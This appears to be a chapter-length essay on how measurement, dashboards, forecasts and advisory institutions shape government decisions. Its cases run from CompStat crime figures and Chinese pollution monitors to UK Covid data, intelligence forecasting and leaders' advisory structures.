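The meetings also gave commanders a reason to record fewer serious crimes. In New York, stealing goods worth more than $1,000 was grand larceny, a felony included in the CompStat totals, while stealing anything cheaper was a misdemeanour and was not included. John Eterno, a retired police captain, and the criminologist Eli Silverman surveyed retired senior officers in 2008. More than 100 said that pressure to reduce crime had led officers to manipulate the figures. Some described colleagues looking up stolen goods on eBay to find a price below the threshold.

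Adrian Schoolcraft, an officer in Brooklyn's 81st Precinct, secretly recorded his superiors in 2008 and 2009. An internal police investigation later confirmed that the precinct had downgraded some crimes and failed to record others. Two former federal prosecutors reviewed the department's figures at the police commissioner's request and concluded in 2013 that misclassification had an appreciable effect on some reported crime rates.

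Downgrading cannot explain most of the fall in crime. The criminologist Franklin Zimring checked the police figures against sources that the police did not control. The health department's death records showed nearly the same fall in murders, and insurers' records showed a similar fall in car theft. Downgrading probably mattered more for the small year-to-year changes that commanders had to answer questions about. If thefts rise by 3% and a precinct downgrades 5% of them, its commander can report a fall.

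Commanders also had to show that their officers were active, which encouraged them to count street stops. New York police recorded more than 685,000 stops in 2011. In 2013 a federal judge ruled the city's practice unconstitutional and found that superiors had pressed officers to make more stops without checking whether they were lawful. The police then cut recorded stops by more than 90%, and murders continued to fall, which suggests that many of the stops had done little to prevent murder.

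### A red flag in Punjab

Pakistan's Punjab province randomly assigned a monitoring system for rural clinics, which no one did with CompStat in precincts. In 2011, researchers who arrived unannounced during opening hours found a doctor at only 24% of clinics. Inspectors had to visit every clinic once a month, but only 23% had received that visit.

*Data and Policy Decisions* (Callen, Gulzar and colleagues, 2020) tested a phone app that replaced the inspectors' paper forms. The app recorded the time and place of each inspection, and the inspector had to photograph everyone he marked as present. The results went straight to an online dashboard for the district's senior health official and the province's health secretary. The researchers introduced the app in 18 randomly chosen districts and left 17 with paper forms. They then sent their own staff, unannounced, to a sample of 850 clinics.

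| Clinics inspected in the previous month | With the app | With paper | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| After about six months | 51.9% | 25.5% | 104% |
| After about a year | 33.8% | 23.5% | 43.8% |

The increase after a year was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. The fading is plausible, though, because inspectors may have worked harder at first, expecting their superiors to watch the dashboard closely, and then learned how much they could still get away with.

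More inspections did not clearly raise attendance among clinic staff. The results for doctors depend on the method, because doctors' attendance was by chance already 17 percentage points higher in the districts that got the app. When Callen and colleagues compared the changes in the two groups of districts, they found no improvement. When they adjusted for each clinic's earlier attendance, they found a gain of 10 points. They had reported suggestive evidence of a 57% rise in doctors' attendance in a 2019 draft, but were more cautious in the final version.

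They also tested whether senior officials acted on what they saw. In the districts with the app, the dashboard showed each inspection as a row in a table. The researchers programmed a row to turn red if three or more of a clinic's seven staff had been absent, and told no one else the rule. They could then compare clinics on either side of the threshold, as Dell and Querubin did with hamlet grades.

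When the researchers' staff next visited, they found a doctor at 23.6% of the clinics that had narrowly avoided a flag and at 41.3% of those that had narrowly received one, an increase of 75%. The researchers did not see how officials responded to flags, but people in the health department thought officials mostly reprimanded the doctors verbally. Flags had no effect on the attendance of other staff.

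This result is based on only 130 inspection reports, and the increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 34 percentage points. It is also no longer statistically significant when the comparison includes clinics with fewer than two absences or more than three. A clinic might improve after an unusually bad day anyway. Callen and colleagues checked for this by comparing clinics that had one absence with those that had two, and clinics that had three with those that had four, and found no similar jump.

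The colour changed which rows officials noticed but gave them no new facts, since they could have counted the absences in the table. This is what we would expect if, as Simon argued, attention is scarcer than information. Few field experiments have tested that idea so directly.

*The Political Economy of Public Sector Absence* (Callen, Gulzar and colleagues, 2022), a later study of the same reform, documented that politicians routinely shielded absent doctors from punishment. The app raised doctors' attendance more in constituencies where elections were closely fought. Elsewhere, an official might see a red row and know that the doctor was friends with a member of the provincial assembly.

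### China's pollution monitors

In Punjab, the photographs made it hard to report a doctor who was not there. False data was a larger problem for China's central government. Local environmental bureaus measured air pollution and sent the results to Beijing, which did not validate them. City leaders' promotions depended partly on those results and partly on economic growth, to which polluting factories contributed.

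From 2012 the government connected the monitoring stations to a network that sent readings to Beijing in real time. Software raised an alert if readings from nearby stations were inconsistent. Cities joined on different dates, and all the stations in a city joined on the same day. The instruments for PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, did not change, so a sudden jump in reported PM10 on the day a city joined would suggest earlier under-reporting.

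Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, looked for such jumps at 654 stations in 123 cities. After adjusting for weather and season, they found that reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately after automation and stayed higher. Their working paper gives the increase as 35 micrograms per cubic metre, compared with an average of 99.5 after automation. By those figures, a city with 100 micrograms in its air had typically been reporting about 65. Satellite measurements of haze did not jump on the same dates, so the air had probably not become dirtier.

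Under-reporting varied widely between cities. Greenstone and colleagues found statistically significant under-reporting in 33 of the 74 cities they could test separately, and in 12 of those 33 it exceeded 75 micrograms. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to under-report more. Cities could choose to join before their deadline, perhaps in a season when cleaner air would disguise the jump. The researchers therefore also reported results for cities that joined on the deadline. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the main result and found that it held under other ways of adjusting for the weather.

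Better measurement helped the public and probably the government. Online searches for face masks rose by 200% and searches for air filters by 28% when the readings became automatic, although officials were also publicising the dangers of pollution at the time. The economists Sebastian Axbard and Zichen Deng estimated that real-time monitoring helped officials enforce the rules and reduced fine particles (PM2.5) by 0.42 to 0.86 micrograms. This gain was small compared with the 50 micrograms or more common in Chinese cities at the time, and the air improved much less than the honesty of the readings.

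### How cities adapted

After automatic monitoring made it harder for cities to alter pollution readings, some officials interfered with the air reaching the sensors. They sprayed water near the sensors, and in Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into them. When the Xi'an readings became suspiciously low, officials removed the material for a while.

In 2016 the central government replaced the cities with six private companies as operators of the stations. Each company worked in several distant provinces, and Beijing paid them directly so that they would not depend on the cities. But the cities could still hire the same companies for other work. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that after the reform a city became 16.6 percentage points more likely to give a contract to the company running its stations, from a base of 12.5%. The increase occurred only in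 cities whose leaders were young enough for another promotion.

After such a contract, the stations reported less pollution, but satellites detected no change. Officials also acted less often against polluting companies within 15 kilometres of a station. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that, in the cities that awarded these contracts, collusion undid 65 to 130% of what the reform had achieved (100% would mean the reform achieved nothing there).

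Yang (2026), who discussed the paper at a conference, questioned this interpretation. The satellite data average pollution over areas about 10 kilometres across. If a city moved a dirty workshop from one kilometre to six kilometres from the station, the station would correctly record cleaner air, but the satellite might detect no change. A city might also hire the company simply because the company already worked there. Yang thinks the reform was probably still worthwhile, since a city that could once falsify its readings without paying anyone now had to give someone a contract.

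Companies and officials did collude in at least one case. In 2018, investigators in Linfen, Shanxi province, found that people had blocked the monitors' air inlets and aimed fans at them, which lowered readings by 30 to 50%. The police detained 16 people, including staff of the monitoring company, and a court sentenced the former head of the environmental bureau to two years in prison. We can't tell from one case how common such schemes were, but the changes around new contracts in many cities suggest that Linfen was not unique.

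Officials can also meet a target without falsifying data and still defeat its purpose. China's river monitors detect only pollution that enters upstream of them. The University of Chicago's *Using Political Incentives to Fight Pollution is Costly and Inefficient* found that local officials were strict with factories just upstream of a monitor and lenient with those downstream. The readings could therefore be accurate while the river below the monitor stayed polluted.

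Similar problems exist outside China. In the United States, states run most air pollution monitors and can face penalties if the readings are too high. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, checked whether monitors stopped recording more often on days when the authorities had forecast bad air. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found suspicious clusters of monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on those days.

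Automation makes some kinds of cheating harder, so cheats need more effort, money or accomplices. But a government that assumes a new system has ended cheating will probably discover the next method late. The Chinese government could detect cheating partly because satellites and, from 2008, the American embassy in Beijing independently measured the same air.

### Showing research to mayors

A supervisor with a dashboard usually knows what he wants, such as for the doctor to be at the clinic, but leaders who choose policies often don't know what will work. Research may help them only if they pay attention to it. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues tested this with Brazilian mayors, who are directly elected and have considerable power over local policy.

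In one experiment, 764 local officials, mostly mayors, guessed how much an early childhood programme would raise children's test scores. They could then learn the result of a real trial by giving up some of their tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Those who received a result generally moved their estimates towards it, and moved further if the trial was large. About a quarter did not change their estimates.

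A larger experiment measured whether mayors acted on research findings. From 1,818 mayors attending a convention in Brasília, the researchers randomly chose 881 to invite to a 45-minute session about trials showing that people pay more of their taxes when the government sends them reminder letters. Of those invited, 37.9% came. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked officials in the mayors' towns whether they were sending such letters. In the control group 32% were, and attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points.

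Since most of the invited mayors stayed away, this implies a difference of only about 4 points between all the mayors invited and those not invited. That is still a worthwhile effect for a short talk. Some mayors may have responded to the reminder that tax collection mattered rather than to the evidence, though Hjort and colleagues found no increase in the use of another common method, offering taxpayers financial incentives. The researchers did not measure whether the towns collected more tax.

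Reminder letters were cheap, few voters would object to them, and the mayors could adopt them without admitting that an existing policy had failed. The experiment shows that some leaders had missed an easy improvement because they lacked information. It is weaker evidence that a president who has sent troops to a war will withdraw them after reading a study.

### What British ministers knew in early 2020

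The Covid-19 pandemic forced heads of government in 2020 to make hard choices within days, using data that changed every morning. Britain's public inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, published its findings on central decision-making in November 2025.

By 12 March 2020 Britain had reported 590 cases and 10 deaths. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that the true numbers were higher and that people could not grasp how quickly small numbers would become very large ones. Briefly's *UK Covid-19 pandemic surveillance was weeks out of date*, a digest of news coverage, reports the inquiry's finding that confirmed cases could also take up to three weeks to reach the health database then in use.

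Old data mislead more when an epidemic grows faster. Today's number of infections is about 2.2 times last week's if infections double every six days, and about five times if they double every three. Until mid-March the government's modellers thought infections were doubling every six or seven days, but then they realised it was every three. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told MPs that this was why his group had called for the remaining measures as soon as possible, according to a transcript quoted by the blog julesandjames (2023). The prime minister, Boris Johnson, announced a lockdown on 23 March.

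Better data would therefore probably have changed the advice sooner. The inquiry adopted an estimate that locking down one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave (Ireland, 2025, *Government response to COVID-19 was 'too little too late', inquiry concludes*). The estimate comes from a model and depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved in a week when many were already staying at home. But infections were doubling every three days, so acting even a few days earlier would have mattered a great deal.

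Poor data only partly excuse the UK's slow response in February 2020, which Hallett called "a lost month". In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, she points out that all four UK governments knew the virus could infect up to 80% of the population in the worst realistic case. They did not need an exact doubling time to start buying protective equipment or expanding testing.

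*Covid Inquiry* (Markson, 2025) reports a finding that the health secretary, Matt Hancock, gave the prime minister's office unjustified assurances about his department's ability to cope, and that the department's top civil servant did not correct them. A dashboard of infections would not have exposed this problem, because the assurances were about the government's own readiness.

### Charts that ministers misread

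The Cabinet Office had a Covid-19 dashboard by 15 March 2020, but its quality was questionable. In a message that the inquiry published and openDemocracy quoted, an official complained that "the boss" had let a colleague, apparently Hancock, get away with "throwing him a random graph". The official proposed briefing the prime minister for five minutes before each meeting on what the data meant and what he should ask.

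In his private evening notes, Vallance wrote on 11 June 2020 that Johnson found "relative and absolute risk almost impossible to understand", and on 22 July that Johnson had struggled with doubling times. Vallance was tired when he wrote these notes at the end of long days, but Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, found that Johnson was not alone and that many ministers lacked confidence in their ability to understand technical material.

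Some of the confusion was over whether ministers were looking at forecasts or scenarios. A forecast estimates what will probably happen over the next week or two, while a scenario estimates what would happen under stated conditions, for example if the government did nothing. In the autumn of 2020 modellers drafted worst-case scenarios, which the government used publicly to justify a second lockdown. When deaths stayed well below the worst figures, newspapers and politicians attacked the modellers for a bad prediction. But the scenarios had assumed no new measures, so the lockdown made them impossible to check.

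Ministers usually received scientific advice as a single agreed view. The minutes left out dissent and only occasionally stated how confident the scientists were. Hallett thought the agreed view was useful but wanted the minutes to record confidence and explain the main uncertainties. The scientists seldom heard what ministers had done with their advice, which one said seemed to disappear "into a black hole". Without that feedback, they could not learn which charts had confused people or which questions they had failed to answer.

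Numbers could also leave out important facts. Kevin Fong, a doctor who advised the health service, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that "data isn't information, information isn't insight". He was worried about how well officials understood the hospitals' remaining capacity, and visited some of the worst-hit intensive care units himself.

### Did better dashboards change decisions?

The UK government handled data better from May 2020, when it set up a Covid-19 Taskforce with its own analysts. Vallance said officials began to ask better questions. Mass testing produced case rates by age and neighbourhood, which helped inform policy, according to *Chapter 4* of the government's technical report on the pandemic. By October ministers were using local figures to put areas of England into different levels of restriction.

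A dashboard could help with this decision because ministers had already agreed that areas with more infections should have tighter rules, and the data showed them which areas those were. The Punjab official had used red flags in a similar way, to decide which doctor to telephone. The dashboard's usefulness here does not show whether the local restrictions controlled the virus well enough, and a national lockdown followed within weeks.

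The choice of when to lock down again was harder. On 21 September 2020 the government's scientific advisers recommended a short lockdown. Ministers had far better data than in March, but Johnson waited until 31 October to announce a lockdown. He had sought out dissenting scientists the day before the advice arrived. He may have judged the economic harm more serious than his advisers did, or hoped that local rules would be enough. Ministers could not determine from the data how many lost jobs or weeks of schooling were worth accepting to prevent a death.

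In 2021 the UK's governments followed the data more closely, making reopening depend on infections, vaccinations and hospital admissions as well as the calendar. When the Delta variant spread, they delayed lifting the last restrictions so that more people could be vaccinated. The inquiry's summary, reposted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), praises this as a lesson learned from the earlier lockdowns. It probably was, but the choice had also become easier, because each week of waiting in June 2021 meant millions more vaccinations, whereas in 2020 nobody knew how long a delay would have to last or what it would gain.

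Other governments, like Britain's, collected more data than their leaders could use. *Navigating the crisis*, a study of governments in the pandemic, found that even governments with strong sources of advice often had little capacity at the centre to combine different kinds of evidence. An epidemiologist could forecast hospital admissions and an economist could forecast unemployment, but someone in the leader's office had to weigh one forecast against the other.

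Supervision is easier to improve than strategic choices, because the official usually knows what good work looks like, can correct a mistake easily and will see the result within weeks. It is also easier to study, because researchers could randomly assign an app to 18 districts, but no one will choose at random which countries lock down. The lack of evidence that dashboards improve strategic choices is therefore only weak evidence that they don't.

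The UK offers a rough comparison, because its four governments drew on much the same scientific advice in the autumn of 2020. Northern Ireland imposed new restrictions on 16 October, Wales began a short lockdown on 23 October, and England waited until 5 November. Infection rates differed somewhat between them, but the leaders also disagreed about how much disruption was justified, even though they shared a set of charts.

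## Forecasting platforms and the advice that reaches leaders

Leaders deciding whether to use force have often been told the odds only in words, without the shared numbers that Britain's four governments had. In early 1961 American military planners put the chance that a CIA-backed landing of Cuban exiles would succeed at about 30%. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". General David Gray, who wrote the report, expected people to read this as "not too good". Kennedy read it as favourable, and the invasion, at the Bay of Pigs, collapsed within three days.

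In the earlier intervention example, a leader should go ahead only if the chance of success is above 37.5%. A leader who hears "30%" should therefore stay out, but may go ahead after hearing only "a fair chance". Kennedy had other reasons to approve the landing, but he weighed them without the planners' estimate.

That estimate may have been good, but it did not reach him. Researchers have now studied both how accurate intelligence agencies' forecasts are and whether anyone uses them.

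### Scoring Canadian forecasts

Few intelligence agencies measure the accuracy of their forecasts. One division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes for the country's most senior officials, made this measurement possible by having analysts attach numerical probabilities to most of the forecasts in internal drafts. An analyst who thought it very unlikely that either of two countries would start a war within six months wrote "1/10" beside the sentence.

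Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, collected these forecasts from 2005 to 2011 and had two experts from outside the division determine what had happened. They scored 1,514 forecasts with clear outcomes. In 94% of these, the analysts had given a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50% to one that didn't. The analysts' Brier score was 0.074.

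The Brier score can be split into three parts, which separate different kinds of skill:

$$B=\bar o(1-\bar o)\;-\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_k N_k(\bar o_k-\bar o)^2\;+\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_k N_k(f_k-\bar o_k)^2$$

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *N*ₖ the number that gave probability *f*ₖ, *ō*ₖ the share of those events that happened, and *ō* the share of all events that happened. The first term is the score from forecasting *ō* every time. The second is the credit for discrimination, or giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. The third is the penalty for poor calibration. For the Canadian analysts the sum was 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074.

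Discrimination is the part of a forecaster's score that a leader can act on. The Foreign Office man who denied every year that war was coming would have scored zero for discrimination, however good his overall score. The Canadian analysts scored about 76% of the maximum possible (0.182 ÷ 0.240). In an earlier study of political experts by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the best forecasters scored about 20%.

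The analysts' main fault was being too cautious. Changing every 75% to 90% and every 90% to 100%, with similar changes at the low end, would have reduced the typical gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequency of events from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. The analysts were more cautious on harder questions and on those more important to policy. Mandel and Barnes suggest that their caution came from having to defend each judgement to sceptical managers and readers.

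Good scores can also come from easy questions. Most countries do not start a war in any given six months, so an analyst who always predicts that they won't will usually be right. Analysts were somewhat better at telling what would happen from what would not on forecasts that experts rated as easier, but they did well on the harder ones too. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up with 2,013 scorable forecasts, found the same skill and the same caution, and no support for the idea that easy topics explained the results. About a sixth of the forecasts were left out of the score because they used words such as "could" or "might", which the division thought too imprecise to turn into numbers. Counting each of these as 50% would have made the Brier score slightly worse, at 0.097, but still good.

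These results come from one division of 15 analysts, so they are weak evidence about other agencies. The division also removed the numbers from its reports before sending them out, so its readers got only words, as Kennedy had.

### Overconfident officials

The people who read intelligence reports also have their own opinions. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO member and partner countries who were attending four defence colleges. Each participant estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. The participants made 63,130 judgements in total.

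Statements that the officials thought 90% likely to be true were true 58% of the time. When officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them would have scored better by answering 50% to every question. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, so they did know something, but their overconfidence cancelled out the value of that knowledge.

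They were also too ready to believe whichever claim they were asked about. Friedman asked some officials how likely it was that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100%. Across 280 such questions, they added up to 110%. If the same habit affects advice, a president who asks whether a plan will work may get a more hopeful answer than one who asks whether it will fail.

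A short warning about overconfidence made officials' answers more accurate. Before the survey, a randomly chosen group spent an average of two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been. They scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better), almost entirely because they gave less extreme answers. That is a good result for two minutes of reading, though the group still did worse than someone who always answered 50%. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

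Different working conditions may explain why these officials were overconfident and the Canadian analysts were underconfident. The analysts were writing about regions they had studied for years, and colleagues and managers reviewed their work. The officials were giving quick answers on dozens of subjects, to questions chosen to test them, and people tend to be more overconfident when questions are hard. Friedman presents the officials' results as a measure of intuition, not of finished analysis.

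If both findings hold more widely, overly cautious analysts are writing "likely" when something is almost certain, for readers who are too sure of their own first impressions.

### A prediction market for spies

A prediction market produces a forecast that no one person has to defend. Participants trade shares that pay, for example, $1 if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a certain date. If the shares trade at 60 cents, the market's forecast is about 60%. Anyone who thinks the true chance is higher can expect to profit by buying, which raises the price.

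In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency announced a public prediction market on political events in the Middle East, then dropped it a day later after senators attacked it as betting on terrorism. In 2010 the US intelligence agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network, with analysts trading points instead of money. It received about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022).

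Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared the market with the agencies' own written work. They took 99 forecasts from 41 well-regarded reports and posted them on the market as questions. Because the reports' forecasts were in words, they had five experienced analysts each read some of the reports and turn the forecasts into probabilities. Before reading a report, the analyst gave a personal forecast for each question. Afterwards, the analyst estimated what probability the report implied, and then what it implied in light of events since. Stastny and Lehner compared these figures with the market price on the same day.

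| Source of the forecast | Average distance from the truth |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.302 |
| Readers' own view, before reading | 0.371 |
| Report as interpreted, allowing for later events | 0.394 |
| Report as interpreted | 0.416 |

The market's forecasts were 0.114 closer to the truth than the reports, on a scale where a 70% forecast of an event that happens is 0.30 from the truth. Traders' knowledge of events that occurred after the reports came out does not seem to be the main reason, because the market's lead was largest on questions posted within about five weeks of a report and almost disappeared on those posted after more than seven.

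David Mandel, who had scored the Canadian forecasts, objected that the study had not really measured the reports. The readers had written down their own opinions just before interpreting the reports, and the two were strongly correlated (0.52). The readers' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's by the Brier score. So the study may have mostly compared the market with five analysts who became less accurate when they had to guess what someone else meant. Traders could also choose their questions, while analysts usually have to answer the ones they are given.

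Stastny and Lehner replied that two forecasts of the same event will be correlated even if neither influences the other. Readers' interpretations correlated more strongly with their own opinions (0.43) than with other readers' (0.26), but the difference suggests that personal opinion explained only about 12% of the variation in interpretations. They also argued that a phrase like "a fair chance" in a report has no underlying numerical probability, so the report should be tested on how readers interpret it.

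That reply is persuasive about the reports' readers but much less so about the analysts who wrote them. Nobody asked those analysts for probabilities, and they might have beaten the market if someone had. But a leader has only the report. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two readers answered, the probabilities they inferred from the reports differed by 50 percentage points or more. These readers were professional analysts, and a president is unlikely to interpret the reports any better.

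The reports were still useful for more than their forecasts. On 37 occasions a reader moved away from a report's conclusion after reading it, and 32 of those changes were improvements. The readers had apparently learned from the report's account of what was driving events, which a market price doesn't provide, and drawn a better conclusion than the report's.

The agencies' research arm, IARPA, also ran a forecasting competition from 2010 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. Its volunteers entered probabilities, some after an hour of training and some working in teams, and a formula combined their forecasts, giving more weight to volunteers with the best records. The combined forecasts were more accurate than the market's.

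### Why almost nobody cited it

The market had little effect on what the agencies wrote. One official whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that 10 to 20 finished reports had ever cited it, or at most two a year. No interviewee knew of any attempt to include the competition's forecasts in a finished report. The National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for all the agencies, took over the market and then gave it back to IARPA. IARPA's job was research rather than running a permanent service, and the funding ended in 2020.

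Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who knew the two projects, from regional analysts to a former national security adviser, and sorted their explanations into five groups. Each person could give more than one explanation.

| Obstacle | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | 15 |
| Lack of interest in probabilities | 56% | 14 |
| Doubt or ignorance about accuracy | 48% | 12 |
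| Difficulty of use | 8% | 2 |
| Opaque methods | 8% | 2 |

They mostly used "bureaucratic politics" to mean that analysts had nothing to gain. No office was responsible for getting the forecasts into reports. The market gave a junior analyst's trade the same weight as a senior expert's, and it left a record of who had been wrong. One interviewee thought that record would make middle managers nervous.

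Those who mentioned lack of interest said that policymakers did not know what to do with a percentage. One argued that few important choices depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. That depends on the choice. In the example above, the threshold lies between 20% and 40%, so the difference changes the decision, but a change from 10% to 30% would not. Another complained that the designers had made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful".

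He had a point. A forecast can be scored only if its question is defined exactly, such as whether fighting between two groups will kill at least 100 people in one week before 1 January. A minister worried about civil war may not care about that threshold. A leader choosing a policy also needs conditional forecasts of what will happen if the government acts and if it does not. These are hard to score because the government can try only one option. Mandel and Barnes had to set aside the 15% of Canadian judgements that were conditional. So the best evidence of accuracy is about forecasts that do not directly address the leader's decision.

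The simplest obstacle was that people did not know the market's track record. One analyst said he had not known the market was of any value and had assumed its users were bored.

Samotin and colleagues found most of their interviewees through earlier forecasting projects or academic research, so the interviewees were probably friendlier to forecasting than the average official. The researchers mainly asked how to make future projects last, and inferred from the answers what had gone wrong with earlier ones. Only one more person gave the top reason than the second. Still, the first three reasons do seem to have mattered more than the last two, at least to these interviewees.

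Even there, opacity may have mattered more than two people's answers suggest, because officials who never used the market had no chance to find it opaque. When the researchers asked what should accompany a crowd forecast in a report, most wanted to know how it had been made or who was in the crowd. One said that readers struggled with probabilities given without reasons, an answer the researchers classified as lack of interest.

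Many interviewees thought that one powerful supporter could have changed this. New York's precinct commanders studied their crime maps because a superior would ask about them, and analysts would presumably look up the market price if the president's staff kept asking for it. About 60% of the interviewees also wanted to require analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Others feared that analysts would treat the requirement as a formality.

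The agencies had never chosen methods mainly for their accuracy. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that the accepted techniques of intelligence analysis came from respected insiders and spread without systematic testing. If so, the agencies dropped a method that had some evidence behind it while keeping others that nobody had shown to work.

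### Who gets to advise the leader

A good estimate also has to reach the leader through someone with access. *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), by the political scientist Tyler Jost, studies how governments arrange that access. *Decision by Design* (Jost 2018), an earlier version of the project, sets out the two views he was testing. One is that soldiers, diplomats and spies push their own interests and make decisions worse. The other is that a chief executive has the tools to control them.

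Jost classified the national security institutions of 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. He uses "institutions" to mean the rules for how officials deal with the leader, such as who sits on the committees that advise on war. He looked at how easily the leader can get information from the foreign ministry, the military and the intelligence services, and whether those bodies can see and challenge one another's information.

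| Type | What the leader hears | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated | Several agencies, which have checked one another's claims | India after its reforms of the late 1990s |
| Siloed | Several agencies, each reporting separately | Pakistan in the 1990s |
| Fragmented | Little from the agencies | India under Jawaharlal Nehru in 1962 |

He also defines a "dictatorial" type, which is rare.

Jost measured performance by judging whether states that started international crises had achieved their main objectives by the end. More than half the time, they had not. States with integrated institutions were significantly less likely than those with siloed or fragmented ones to start a crisis and fall short of their main objectives. In *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, a review of Jost's book, Mastro (2025) considers the book's main statistical contribution to be the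 finding that institutional design predicts performance better than whether a country is a democracy.

The failure rate can understate what good advice achieves. Suppose a badly advised government starts 50 crises and fails in 30 of them, or 60%. With better advice, it doesn't start 15 of the crises that would have failed and, by mistake, 2 of the 20 that would have succeeded. It now fails in 15 crises out of 33, or 45%. The number of failures has halved, but the failure rate has fallen by only a quarter.

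Jost measures results rather than the quality of decisions, and a bad decision sometimes turns out well. He told the podcast and newsletter ChinaTalk, in *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, that he therefore looks for patterns over many crises. A leader who keeps taking gambles with a 5% chance of success may win once but will not keep winning.

### Mao in 1962 and 1969

China under Mao Zedong allows a comparison within one leader's rule. In the spring of 1962, while the mainland was suffering after the Great Leap Forward, Chiang Kai-shek prepared to attack it from Taiwan. Mao learned of this early and took the threat seriously. Diplomats and officers both attended the meetings that followed and spoke fairly openly. The foreign ministry suspected that Chiang was acting without American support and asked the United States through the two countries' ambassadors in Warsaw. Kennedy personally approved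 the reply, which confirmed the ministry's suspicion. Mao mobilised troops but did not attack.

By 1969 Mao had purged much of the foreign policy bureaucracy in the Cultural Revolution. He feared a Soviet attack and thought a show of force would deter one, so Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on the border that March. Soviet records contain no sign that Moscow had been planning a war, but it escalated in response to the ambush, opening a second front in the west by August and hinting at nuclear strikes by the autumn. Jost argues that Mao brought about the danger he was trying to prevent.

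The committees were not the only thing that had changed by 1969. Mao was older and more suspicious, and the Soviet Union had invaded Czechoslovakia the year before. He might therefore have dismissed a foreign ministry that told him to wait, though he would at least have had to hear its advice.

### Why a leader might prefer worse advice

Jost attributes poor advice to the political risk that good advice carries for leaders. Well-informed officials who attend a leader's meetings can leak information, brief his rivals, oppose his policies in public or, in some countries, remove him.

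A sensible leader could choose to know less. Suppose, for illustration, that integrated institutions would lower the chance of failure in a crisis from 60% to 40%, and that a failure would do the leader 20 units of personal harm. The advice is then worth 0.2 × 20 = 4 units to him per crisis. Suppose that it also raises the chance that officials remove him from office by 5 percentage points, and that losing office would do him 100 units of harm. His expected loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5 units. If he expects one crisis, he excludes the officials, even if a failure would do his country 200 units of harm and the advice would be worth 40 units to it. If he expects three crises, he includes them, because the advice is worth 12 units to him, more than the 5 he expects to lose.

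This roughly matches the pattern Jost reports. Leaders who do not fear their officials tend to choose integrated institutions. Leaders who do fear them tend to choose fragmented institutions if they care mostly about domestic affairs, but often settle for silos if they face serious threats abroad. Silos let each agency report but make it harder for agencies to combine against the leader.

Shutting officials out also changes what they write. Jost told ChinaTalk that officials in such a system try to find out what the boss thinks and look for evidence to support it. If they cannot, they write something bland enough to be safe whatever happens. Filipp Golikov's March 1941 report to Stalin came close to this, describing invasion plans in detail but reaching a reassuring conclusion.

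A leader who has frightened his staff ought to know that their agreement means little. In the first section's example, a leader who knew that subordinates had altered the reports could ignore the reports and be no worse off than if he had never received them. Jost accepts this logic but doubts that leaders follow it, because they enjoy hearing that they were right. They discount flattering reports too little and become more confident even though their evidence is worse.

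### Is it the institutions?

Leaders choose these arrangements, which makes it hard to know what causes the failures. A leader who fears his own officials may also be more likely to start a foreign crisis to strengthen his position at home, and might fail just as often with excellent advice. Defeat can also lead a country to improve its committees and become more cautious at the same time. Mastro notes that American allies are more likely to have integrated institutions. They may also do better in crises because the United States supports them.

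Some of Jost's evidence makes it unlikely that institutions merely reflect a leader's personality or a country's constitution. Nearly two in five leaders since 1946 changed their institutions enough to move from one type to another, and most of those did so years after taking office. But leaders tend to make such changes when politics at home or abroad has shifted, and those shifts could affect their crises directly.

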